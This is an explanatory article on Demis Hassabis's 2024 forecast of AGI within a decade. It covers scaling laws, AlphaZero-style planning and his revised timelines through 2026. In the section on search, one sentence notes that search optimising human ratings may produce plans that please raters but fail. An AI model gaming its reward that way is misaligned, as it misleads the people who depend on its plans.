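# Demis Hassabis's February 2024 forecast on Hard Fork: AGI within a decade

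## The February 2024 interview and the wording of the forecast

In February 2024 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, told the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that systems resembling artificial general intelligence could arrive within the next decade. He added that existing methods might stop producing progress before then unless researchers developed something substantially new. The interview was six days after Google announced a new model, Gemini 1.5.

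Hassabis designed video games and then took a doctorate in neuroscience before co-founding DeepMind in London in 2010. The company became known for programs that learn to play games, including AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’* (Bove, 2023) reported that Google merged its core AI research team with DeepMind in April 2023 and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become DeepMind's chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

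Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Hassabis uses the term for a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Others use a less demanding definition, such as a system that can do most paid work as well as people do. In the years before the interview, models improved mainly through scaling, which means training a model with more computing power, more data and more parameters (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts). Hassabis thought scaling was necessary for AGI but probably not sufficient.

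### Gemini 1.5 and its long memory

Google announced Gemini 1.5 on 15 February 2024, a week after it released its largest model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The new model used a mixture-of-experts design, which routes each request to a group of smaller "expert" networks to speed up answers (Google, 2024). Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in the announcement, *Our next-generation model*, that the mid-sized version, 1.5 Pro, performed about as well as 1.0 Ultra while using less computing power.

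Most of the attention went to the context window, the amount of text, audio or video that a model can take in at once. Engineers measure it in tokens, the fragments of words, images or sound that a model processes. Gemini 1.0 could handle 32,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a standard window of 128,000, and Google let a small group of developers and business customers try a million, which is roughly 700,000 words, 11 hours of audio or an hour of video. The team reached ten million in research tests. Nikolay Savinov, a lead on the project, said in *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024) that the original target had been 128,000 and that ten million was already close to the thermal limit of Google's chips.

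In one of Google's tests of long inputs, Gemini 1.5 Pro found a short statement hidden in blocks of text of up to a million tokens 99% of the time. In another, testers gave the model a grammar manual for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. It then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material.

The Kalamang test shows both why people connected the longer context window with general intelligence and why they shouldn't have read too much into it. A longer window lets a model consult more material while it answers, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. Machel Reid, a scientist on the team, told Gartenberg that the model can't translate into Kalamang without the manual in front of it. The model loses the skill in a new session without the manual, whereas a student who had worked through the same book would keep at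 least some of it. The hidden-statement test is narrower still, because it measures retrieval. A system can find a planted sentence without being able to plan anything or to tell whether the sentence is true.

Hassabis drew the same distinction in *Demis Hassabis*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published that month. He said that for more general use, AI assistants still needed planning and search (exploring possible lines of action or reasoning and choosing among them), as well as personalization and episodic memory. By memory he meant the ability to recall what a user said a hundred conversations ago, something beyond "just long context windows". The gap remained about two years later, when he told Alex Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy* that continual learning, the ability to acquire and keep new knowledge after a model's initial training, "has not been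 cracked yet". Gemini 1.5 therefore explains the timing of the *Hard Fork* interview better than it explains the forecast, for which Hassabis gave a much older reason.

### What he said

The hosts, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, recorded the conversation on Wednesday 21 February. The New York Times released it two days later as Hard Fork's *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis* (2024), an episode of just under 57 minutes. Between the recording and the release, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people, after critics pointed to its pictures of people of color in Nazi-era uniforms. AGI was one of many topics, and the forecast comes from a segment of less than five minutes. In the chapter list for the video version, Hard Fork's *Demis Hassabis on Chatbots to AGI* (2024), that segment runs from 29:24 to 34:04 and is followed by a discussion of how society should prepare.

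This account of that part of the interview relies on a paraphrase, so the exact words may differ. Shortform, a company that condenses books and podcasts, summarized the episode in *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis*. According to the summary, Hassabis recalled that DeepMind's 2010 business plan had set out a 20-year timeline for AGI and said the company was on track. He said he would not be surprised to see systems with AGI capabilities within the next decade, or even sooner, but he was unsure whether current techniques would get there without major innovation.

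Shortform's page paraphrases the forecast in three ways that differ in meaning. In the detailed passage, Hassabis says he would not be surprised if AGI arrived within a decade. The shorter overview above it describes him as "expecting it to potentially arrive" in that time, and in the introduction he suggests that AGI is potentially a decade away. Someone who thinks AGI is a decade away would be somewhat surprised to see it in three years, while someone who thinks it could come within a decade might not be.

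A verbatim version of the forecast comes from the other interview. Patel asked Hassabis for his timelines and mentioned that Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, had named 2028 as his most likely year and perhaps also his median. Hassabis said he did not have "specific numbers" because there were so many unknowns, and human ingenuity kept producing surprises that could change the timeline. He then said that DeepMind had thought of itself in 2010 as a 20-year project and was on track, which he found remarkable because 20-year projects usually remain 20 years away. He ended by saying, "I wouldn't be surprised if we had AGI-like systems within the next decade."

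The two answers make the same points in the same order, which suggests that Hassabis had a settled reply to the question and that Shortform's detailed passage is close to what he told Roose and Newton. Quoting the sentence as coming from *Hard Fork* is still a mistake. The answers differ in at least one important way, since "or even sooner" appears only in the *Hard Fork* summary. An argument shouldn't rest on those three words without a recording or transcript to confirm them.

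### What the sentence commits him to

"Wouldn't be surprised" implies a minimum probability but no maximum. Someone who gave AGI a one-in-fifty chance of arriving by 2034 would be surprised to see it, so Hassabis's estimate must have been well above that. But people are routinely unsurprised by events they gave a 30% or a 90% chance of happening, so the phrase is consistent with either estimate. Someone could also say it and be equally unsurprised if AGI failed to arrive.

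This matters to anyone who wants to score the forecast. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If there is no AGI by February 2034, a forecaster who had said 30% scores 0.09 and one who had said 90% scores 0.81. If AGI does arrive by then, the scores are 0.49 and 0.01. Either forecaster could sincerely have said Hassabis's sentence in 2024. Legg's answer was more useful because it gave a most likely year and a median (the year by which the chance of arrival reaches one half), and later events can count against both.

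"AGI-like" is even looser. Hassabis offered no test for it, and elsewhere in the conversation with Patel he spoke of "nascent AGI systems or proto-AGI systems" and, separately, of "the final AGI system". He evidently pictured AGI arriving by degrees. A system that lacks some obvious human abilities might satisfy the forecast if "AGI-like" refers to the early end of that range, but not if it refers to AGI as he usually defines it. The closest he came to a checklist was naming the capabilities he thought were missing at the time: planning and search, episodic memory, personalization, and enough factual reliability to be useful in science. But he named them as things a good assistant would need, and never said that a system with all of them would be AGI.

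Ten years from the recording is February 2034. In both interviews Hassabis also invoked the 20-year plan, which points to 2030, about four years earlier. The two dates don't conflict. If by "on track" he meant that 2030 was as likely to be too early as too late, then he put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at about one half and the chance by February 2034 higher, which would make "wouldn't be surprised" an understatement. He may instead have meant only that the work had reached roughly the stage the founders hoped for after 14 years, with the remaining distance still uncertain. His joke about projects that are always 20 years away favors the first reading, because its point is that DeepMind's remaining time had been shrinking, from 20 years to about six.

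Hassabis has since explained that the 20-year figure came from blog posts Legg used to write, which extrapolated the growth of computing power and the progress of algorithms and put AGI about 20 years from DeepMind's founding. The guess was specific and made early, when very few people were working on AGI, and it deserves some credit for that. But to say in 2024 that it was "on track", Hassabis had to judge how far away AGI still was, which is what the forecast itself tries to estimate. The 20-year plan therefore shows that his view had been steady but gives little independent reason to think it correct.

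His public statements from the year before look similar. On 2 May 2023, at a conference hosted by the Wall Street Journal, he said that he saw no reason for progress to slow, that it might even accelerate, and that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", as Bove reported. That remark leads with the short end of the range, while the sentence he gave Patel nine months later mentions only the long end. The change need not be a retreat, since "could be" and "wouldn't be surprised" are both statements of possibility, and if the *Hard Fork* summary is right about "or even sooner", he still allowed for the short end. The deadline did move, from May 2033 to February 2034, and if someone repeats "within a decade" every year, the deadline never arrives. The fixed date of 2030 at least partly protects Hassabis from the charge of doing this. He has also narrowed the range since.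 *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he expects AGI in two to three years.

### The question about catastrophe

At 38:31 in the *Hard Fork* episode, the hosts asked Hassabis for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. He refused to give one. According to notes by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, Hassabis said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of neural networks, disagree completely about the danger, which he took as a sign that nobody knows. He thought it made no sense to put a number on the risk, but said it was not zero, which was enough to justify preparing well before the eve of AGI. He hoped to have a better answer in five years.

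Mowshowitz inferred from that last remark that a person who expects to know more about the risk in five years probably doesn't expect AGI much sooner than that. Five years from the interview is February 2029, and it would have been odd for Hassabis to promise a better estimate of AGI's dangers by then if he had thought AGI likely by 2026.

The inference holds up but supports only a limited conclusion. The conversation with Patel gives it some support. Hassabis said there that researchers needed to develop proper evaluations "in the next few years, in the time before those systems start arriving", which places the first arrivals at least a few years off. He also thought existing systems were not dangerous but might become so in a few years, and that laboratories might want to isolate their most sensitive machines from outside networks within three to five years. These remarks are hard to reconcile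 with an expectation of AGI in 2025 or 2026, but they are consistent with 2029 or 2030. A better answer in February 2029 would still come before the end of the 20-year plan, and Mowshowitz also took the reply to Patel to imply that AGI-like systems were on track for 2030.

The five years may also have meant very little. Hassabis was speaking about research on risk, which could progress on its own schedule, and "ask me again in five years" is a natural way to deflect an awkward question. He avoided giving a number in both interviews, for the danger in one and for the date in the other. The remark is reasonable evidence that in early 2024 he did not expect AGI within two or three years, but it doesn't show whether he expected it in, say, 2030 or 2034.

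## How far Hassabis thought scaling would go

Hassabis qualified his ten-year forecast by saying that current techniques might hit a wall without innovation, which would have to be worthy of a Nobel Prize, according to Shortform's summary of *Hard Fork*. In the transcript of his conversation with Patel the same month, he said it was an empirical question whether scaling would run into "an asymptote or a brick wall". He said nobody knew the answer, so Google should push scaling as hard as it could to find out. But he also called better large models "clearly a necessary, but probably insufficient component of an AGI system".

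Those two remarks are compatible, because scaling could keep improving models without ever giving them something AGI needs, such as the ability to plan. Hassabis said he did not know whether scaling would hit a wall, meaning that larger models would stop getting better. He leaned toward thinking that scaling would not be enough for AGI, though he described this as only "a loose betting".

Hassabis told Patel to think of half of DeepMind's effort as scaling and half as inventing the next architectures and algorithms. The split was figurative, and the halves overlap. Some new ideas fail in small models but work in large ones, so inventing also takes a lot of computing power. Scaling also takes invention, as he later told the technology newsletter Big Technology. This makes his claim harder to test, because if a much larger Gemini turned out to be AGI, he could point to any number of inventions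 that went into it. The claim is meaningful only if "innovation" means something like a new kind of algorithm. He did name a candidate, search of the kind AlphaZero uses.

### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known scaling law came from his own company. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the results:

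L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. A loss of 1.94 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because human writing isn't fully predictable. A/Nᵃ is the penalty for a finite model, since even a perfectly trained network of N parameters can't capture every pattern in language. B/Dᵇ is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The constants A and B set the size of the penalties, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

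The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. To test their analysis, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives penalties of about 0.083 and 0.163 and a predicted loss of 1.94. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and the team found it best to increase the two in about equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each would therefore grow by a factor of about 3.16, reducing the penalties to 0.056 and 0.118 and the predicted loss to 1.86.

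That step closes about 29% of the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor of 1.69. The next tenfold increase closes about the same share of a smaller gap, so it lowers the loss by less. The formula has no wall, meaning a size beyond which further training stops helping. The loss does approach the floor, E, but E is a limit on predicting text, and nobody could tell from it what a model with a loss of 1.70 would be able to do.

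The constants are now mainly of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the 2022 paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). The original team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also made the fit worse. The new estimates were E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. Both versions appear below, starting from Chinchilla.

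| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 fit | Loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 1,000× | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |

The disagreement roughly doubles over the three steps. By the last row, the 2022 fit predicts a loss of 1.78, which is below the refit's floor, the lowest loss it allows for a model of any size, even though both fits describe the same experiments. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with much smaller models. Repeated fits agreed well near the data but gave wildly different values for the floor. That value is needed to find where scaling levels off, so Hassabis had good reason to call the question empirical.

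The table also depends on fresh data not running out, even at 44 trillion tokens, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula on the assumption that a model has more text available than it uses. Patel asked whether models could get past a shortage by generating their own training material. Hassabis was "very optimistic". Labs had barely used video, he said, and could add data from realistic simulations and from systems that play against or talk to each other. But he admitted that making synthetic data add something new, instead of more of what the model already had, would need a whole science that was still in its infancy.

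### Ten times at a time

Patel asked why Google hadn't made Gemini ten times bigger right away if scaling works. Hassabis first said that only so much computing power fits in one data center and that training across several is hard. He then said that scaling laws don't "just work by magic". Engineers have to adjust the recipe at each new size, which he called "a bit of an art form". Predictions several orders of magnitude ahead sometimes fail, so a lab needs models of intermediate size to correct its course. He thought one order of magnitude was about the most to attempt between generations.

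In the worked example, the larger model reaches a loss of 1.86 only if its builders train it as well as the team trained the models used for the fit. DeepMind had learned this from experience. Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI had earlier advised labs to use a tenfold increase in compute mostly to make models larger, with 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this advice partly to the use of one schedule for the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) in runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they should have. Many of the models in those earlier experiments were also very small.

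DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, was one of the models that were too large for their data. The 2022 formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, which used about the same amount of compute and did better on a wide range of tests. That difference, which came from dividing the same compute differently between parameters and data, is more than two thirds of the improvement the formula predicts from ten times the compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* led to a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this ratio only minimizes loss for a given training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more data than that because they are cheaper to run.

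Later work on extrapolation mostly supports Hassabis's caution. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to the smaller-compute runs in the 2022 data and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The formula had described the full set of runs well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, scaling laws fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters still worked at 268 million, about one order of magnitude larger, but became unreliable beyond that.

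The same experiments give more mixed evidence about adjusting recipes. Lourie, Cho and their coauthors couldn't see a scaling law when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. But good settings were easier to find for larger models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If that trend continued, adjusting recipes would get easier with scale. However, Chinchilla is over 200 times larger than any model in the study, so these results are weak evidence about what Hassabis's engineers faced.

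As a better counterexample, Patel said that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's training loss from models that used tens of thousands of times less compute. Hassabis replied that labs can often predict the loss, but that it may not translate into scores on mathematics or on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

This caution matters more than the others for a forecast of AGI, and it has good evidence behind it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined results on 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18. On the other 28, it was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, or got worse. The pattern could even depend on the set-up. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's models improved steadily, while those of another group, which had offered a different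 number of answer choices, went up and down.

Loss is still informative, because models trained on the same data with equal loss tend to have equal abilities, even if their sizes differ. So a lab can use loss to tell which of two designs is better without knowing what the better one will be able to do. In the worked example, the formula predicts a loss of 1.86, but someone has to build the model to find out whether it can plan a trip or check a proof. AGI is defined by abilities, so a loss curve cannot show when it will arrive.

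### Search on top of a model

Planning was the ability that Hassabis most wanted to add, in the form of "AlphaZero-like planning mechanisms" on top of a large model.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues, including Hassabis, explained how AlphaZero works in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). A neural network takes in a board position and gives each legal move a probability, which is a guess at which moves deserve attention. It also estimates how the game will end. Before it moves, the program simulates many continuations. In each one it favors moves that the network rates highly, moves that led to good positions in earlier simulations, and moves it hasn't tried much. The program then chooses its move according to how often it explored each option.

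The program trains by playing against itself. After each game, training shifts the network's estimates toward the actual result and its move probabilities toward the moves the search chose. The network gradually learns to predict immediately what previously took a long search to find, and the next search starts from those better predictions. Starting from random play and the rules of chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of chips. It then lost none of the 100 games in their match.

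Hassabis used chess to explain to Patel why better models need less search. He said that for each decision, traditional engines such as Stockfish or Deep Blue might look at millions of possible moves, AlphaZero at tens of thousands of positions, and a human champion at perhaps a few hundred moves. His number for AlphaZero is closer to what it searched in a second than in a whole move. Silver and colleagues measured 80,000 positions per second for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish. Each program had a minute per move in their match, so AlphaZero could examine nearly five million positions. Hassabis's argument depends on the ratio between the programs' search rates, and Stockfish's rate was nearly 900 times AlphaZero's.

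Rough arithmetic shows where such a ratio can come from. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that looked at all of them, four moves deep, would face 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, lines of play. If it could rule out all but 12 moves at each turn, it would face about 21,000 lines, and with five moves per turn only 625. These move counts are only illustrative, because real programs search unevenly and Stockfish also discards many moves. But the saving multiplies at every level, so slightly better judgment about each move greatly shrinks the whole search. A good estimate of who is winning also helps, because the program doesn't have to play every line out to checkmate.

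Evaluating fewer positions doesn't reduce computing proportionally, since AlphaZero runs a neural network on the positions it evaluates. Patel raised this problem for large language models, because running one at every branch of a search tree would take a great deal of computing. Hassabis answered that hardware keeps improving and that a more accurate model needs fewer branches. On this view, a lab would get more out of both scaling and search by pursuing them together.

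In the month of the interviews, a DeepMind team published a test of how far a better model can replace search in chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network of the type that underlies language models on ten million games in which the chess program Stockfish had scored the moves. Without any explicit search, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games against people. This is limited evidence that a large enough model won't need search at all, because the 15 billion scores it learned from came from Stockfish's search, and even the largest networks didn't copy Stockfish perfectly. For problems that no existing program can solve, no program can supply such scores.

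Chess also has a clear reward. Every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and AlphaZero's training improves its estimates by comparing them with that result. A business plan has no such score, or gets one years later for reasons that may have little to do with the plan. Developers can use human ratings instead, but a powerful search may then find plans that please the raters but don't work. Hassabis accepted that choosing the right goal "can be a lot harder" for real-world problems, but thought that a suitable one can usually be found for scientific problems.

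That seems right for proving a theorem, where a computer can check the answer. But Hassabis also told Patel that the hardest part of science is asking the right question, and that the systems of the time could not really do it. Search helps once somebody has stated a problem precisely. AGI as Hassabis defines it would also have to find the problem, and AlphaZero offers no obvious method for that.

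Planning is also harder in the real world than in a game. AlphaZero can calculate exactly what position each move will produce, but an assistant planning a week of meetings has to predict how people will respond, and its errors build up over a long plan. This is why Hassabis wanted large models to become "more and more reliable world models" as well as better at writing text.

The other gap Hassabis stressed was memory of past conversations, which the scaling formula doesn't cover. N and D describe a training run that is already over, and lowering the loss doesn't give a model access to what its user said last month. Hassabis connected memory with planning through his doctoral research. He had argued that people reconstruct memories from familiar parts rather than replaying them like a videotape, and that imagination combines the same parts into something new, for purposes such as planning.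 He thought current systems probably lacked this. If so, a searchable record of old conversations would fill only part of the gap.

### Between the scaling hypothesis and the dead end

Patel summed up the strong scaling hypothesis as the idea that enough compute, applied to a wide enough range of data, produces intelligence. The best argument for it is that text records the results of human thinking. A model that keeps getting better at predicting text must eventually learn whatever produced the text, since the surest way to predict the next line of a proof is to follow the proof. The model would then have to learn planning as its loss fell toward E, and engineers wouldn't need to add it.

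Hassabis had reason to be tentative about his bet on planning, because he had underestimated scaling before. He told Patel that five years earlier he would have said that learning concepts and abstractions might take another algorithmic breakthrough, but large models had since learned them anyway, at least implicitly. He was also surprised by how much models had learned about the world from language alone. One explanation he offered was that the people who rate a model's answers during training pass on some of their own experience of reality.

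Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took the opposite view. He has argued that language models learn from text, which leaves out most of what a child learns about the physical world by watching it, and that they produce one token after another without planning ahead. In his view, a bigger model of the same kind would have the same defects, so researchers aiming at human-level intelligence should instead build a system that learns to predict the world itself and uses those predictions to plan.

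LeCun and Hassabis largely agreed that AI still needed planning, lasting memory and a better grasp of the physical world, but they disagreed about whether to build these onto large language models or start again. Hassabis wanted to improve the models' grasp of the physical world by training the same models on images, audio and video. Albergotti (2025), in *Demis Hassabis on what’s next after his Nobel Prize*, described this as a bet by DeepMind that reasoning would come through multimodal data and that text alone wouldn't get there faster. Hassabis told Big Technology that he didn't share LeCun's view of large models as a dead end, and that the only debate in his mind was whether they were "a key component or the only component" of AGI.

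Hassabis told Patel he was betting that large models would be a "key component" of AGI, but not enough on their own. He allowed that a system might in theory learn everything from scratch, as AlphaZero learned chess, but saw no sense in ignoring what people had already written down. This middle position is easier to defend than either extreme, but it would be proved wrong if a model reached AGI through size and data alone, or if an AGI had no large model inside it. Later reasoning models are harder to judge, because they are large models that learn to explore and compare lines of reasoning within their own output, without a separate search program. Hassabis could count that as the planning he asked for, while a defender of the strong scaling hypothesis could say that the model had learned to plan by itself.

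## What Hassabis has forecast since, 2024 to 2026

Hassabis repeated the forecast almost word for word on Google DeepMind's podcast in August 2024, and again said that the 20-year plan was on track. A decade from that date ends in August 2034, six months later than in the original forecast. He also said that nobody knew how to design a system that could invent Go or come up with the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He has used versions of that example ever since.

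His next estimate was much shorter. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was "probably three to five years away", which means between January 2028 and January 2030. Unlike the February 2024 forecast, this one could prove too early or too late, since AGI in either 2027 or 2033 would count against it. Hassabis said that the systems of the time lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning (splitting a large goal into smaller ones) and long-term memory, and were strong in some areas but surprisingly weak in others. They also couldn't invent scientific hypotheses of their own, an ability he said he had always treated as a benchmark for AGI.

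### Back on Hard Fork, May 2025

Hassabis returned to *Hard Fork* in May 2025, during Google's annual developer conference. The day before, he had shared a stage with Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who had come back to the company to work on AI. Brin said AGI would arrive before 2030, and Hassabis said just after. Brin accused him of sandbagging, meaning deliberately giving a late date so that he could beat it. In the episode, *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future* (2025), the hosts pointed out that the two men presumably saw the same research and plans, and asked why they disagreed.

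Hassabis replied that there "wasn't that much difference" if Brin was just before 2030 and he was just after. He added that he had a probability distribution, with most of it between five and ten years away, or May 2030 to May 2035. The midpoint of that range is late 2032, so the gap with Brin is small only at the near end. His two answers are consistent if the distribution peaks soon after 2030 and has a long tail. His most likely date would then be close to Brin's, but he would also see a good chance of AGI arriving several years later.

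Hassabis didn't respond to the charge of sandbagging, and his new range doesn't overlap with the one he had given Kantrowitz four months earlier. "Three to five years" from January 2025 ends in January 2030, and "five to ten" from May 2025 starts in May 2030. He still told the hosts that his timeline had been "pretty consistent" since 2010. Sandbagging would explain the later date, but he may just have been speaking loosely on one of the two occasions.

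Hassabis said his range was wide partly because it is hard to predict anything that far ahead. He was also unsure how many more breakthroughs AGI would take, and people disagree about what counts as AGI. By his own definition, an AGI should be able to do everything the human brain can do, "even theoretically". A system that could do what a typical person can would be a big economic milestone, but he wouldn't call it AGI.

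He thought the systems of 2025 fell short of that bar in invention and consistency. He said that solving a mathematical conjecture is "pretty good", but that inventing one mathematicians would consider as significant as the Riemann hypothesis is much harder. He also said that even top experts should find it very difficult to catch an AGI making mistakes, especially trivial ones, whereas an ordinary person could easily find flaws in the systems of the time. He called consistency a requirement of generality, which makes sense because a system that solves a hard problem but fails on an easy variant has learned something narrower than its best results suggest.

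The hosts asked whether many small improvements or one big breakthrough would close these gaps. Hassabis expected both to help. He gave AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for better computer programs, as an example of building something new on top of a large model. A fast Gemini model proposes many altered versions of a program, and a larger Gemini model picks out the promising ones. An evaluation function then scores each version automatically, and the scores determine which go into the next round. Most of the changes are useless, but a few lead to programs the model wouldn't have found by itself. DeepMind had used the system to improve chip designs, the scheduling of work in its data centers, and matrix multiplication.

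Like AlphaZero, AlphaEvolve needs a way to score its solutions, and Hassabis acknowledged that this limited it to fields such as mathematics and coding. Nobody has a formula for how important a new conjecture is. AlphaEvolve was therefore evidence of progress in solving problems, but it left the gap in invention about as wide as before.

### From Davos to "the foothills of the singularity"

Hassabis made his strongest public case for scaling at a San Francisco conference in December 2025. He said that labs must push it "to the maximum", because it would at minimum be a key component of the final system and "could be the entirety of the AGI system". Business Insider's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI scaling 'must be pushed'* paraphrased him as saying that scaling alone would likely lead to AGI, but also that he suspected AGI would need one or two other breakthroughs. Those claims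 contradict each other, and in the quotation he said only that scaling "could" be enough. His view of scaling had hardly changed since 2024. On DeepMind's podcast around the same time, in a transcript copied by Versolexis, he again described the lab's effort as split equally between scaling and innovation and bet that AGI would need both.

He was more specific at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI might take one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. He said that scaling up existing ideas might be enough but, if pushed, he would say it probably wasn't. He put AGI "five to ten years away", or between January 2031 and January 2036.

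He also described AGI more fully than before. It would have to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and create a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart did. He then added physical intelligence, the bodily control that elite athletes have. He thought existing systems were "nowhere near" the creative part and that robotics was a long way off too.

In an interview with Bloomberg that same week, he dismissed Elon Musk's talk of the singularity as "very premature", according to Stellar Moments' summary, *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). The term, popular in science fiction, refers to a time when machine intelligence transforms the world faster than people can follow.

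Hassabis sounded more confident by April. On the venture capital podcast 20VC, he said there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, or by April 2031, and that this view hadn't changed since 2010. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he said AI still needed continual learning, long-term planning, better memory and greater consistency. He called current systems "jagged intelligences" because they could do amazingly well on a question worded one way and fail at something elementary when the wording changed slightly. He said scaling still brought gains, though they were "a bit less" than at the start.

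In May, four months after the Bloomberg interview, he closed a talk at Google's developer conference by saying that people would look back and realize they had been standing in "the foothills of the singularity". He explained the line a few days later in a conversation at Stanford, published in June (McDowell, 2026). By the singularity he meant the new era that would begin around the arrival of AGI. *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*, in Business Chief, gives his date for AGI as "2030 plus or minus a year". He also said that AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, had become useful that year, and that several things he had thought were further off had already arrived. His tone had changed, though the foothills line is compatible with "very premature", since foothills come before the mountain.

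Some of that change was deliberate. Hassabis told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*) that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare more urgently. He also said that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, though 2029 was now possible, and that he was more confident the industry had found the right technical path. His stronger language in May is therefore weak evidence that his probabilities changed, and his new mention of 2029 is better evidence, though of a small change.

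In July, Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". The following month he handed the running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

He gave his shortest estimate yet in October, when he told the Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away, or between October 2028 and October 2029. Kanchwala quotes him as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) gives the same range in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Both are second-hand accounts of the Journal's profile. The range is probably right, but they may have left out any qualification he attached to it.

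### Whether the forecast moved

| When he spoke | What he said | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Wouldn't be surprised by AGI-like systems within the next decade | By February 2034 |
| August 2024 | Wouldn't be surprised by AGI in the next decade | By August 2034 |
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years away | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| May 2025 | Most of the probability five to ten years away | May 2030 to May 2035 |
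| January 2026 | Five to ten years away | January 2031 to January 2036 |
| April 2026 | Very good chance within five years | By April 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030 plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years away | October 2028 to October 2029 |

Hassabis's 2024 and 2026 forecasts differ in strength, so the gap of almost three years between their deadlines, February 2034 and April 2031, doesn't measure a change of mind. Someone who gave AGI a 60% chance by April 2031 and an 80% chance by February 2034 the whole time could honestly have said in 2024 that AGI within a decade wouldn't be surprising, and in 2026 that there was a very good chance of it within five years.

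A forecast's horizon also shortens as time passes, even if the predicted date stays the same. A forecaster who expected AGI at the end of 2030 would have said "about seven years" in February 2024 and "about four" in October 2026.

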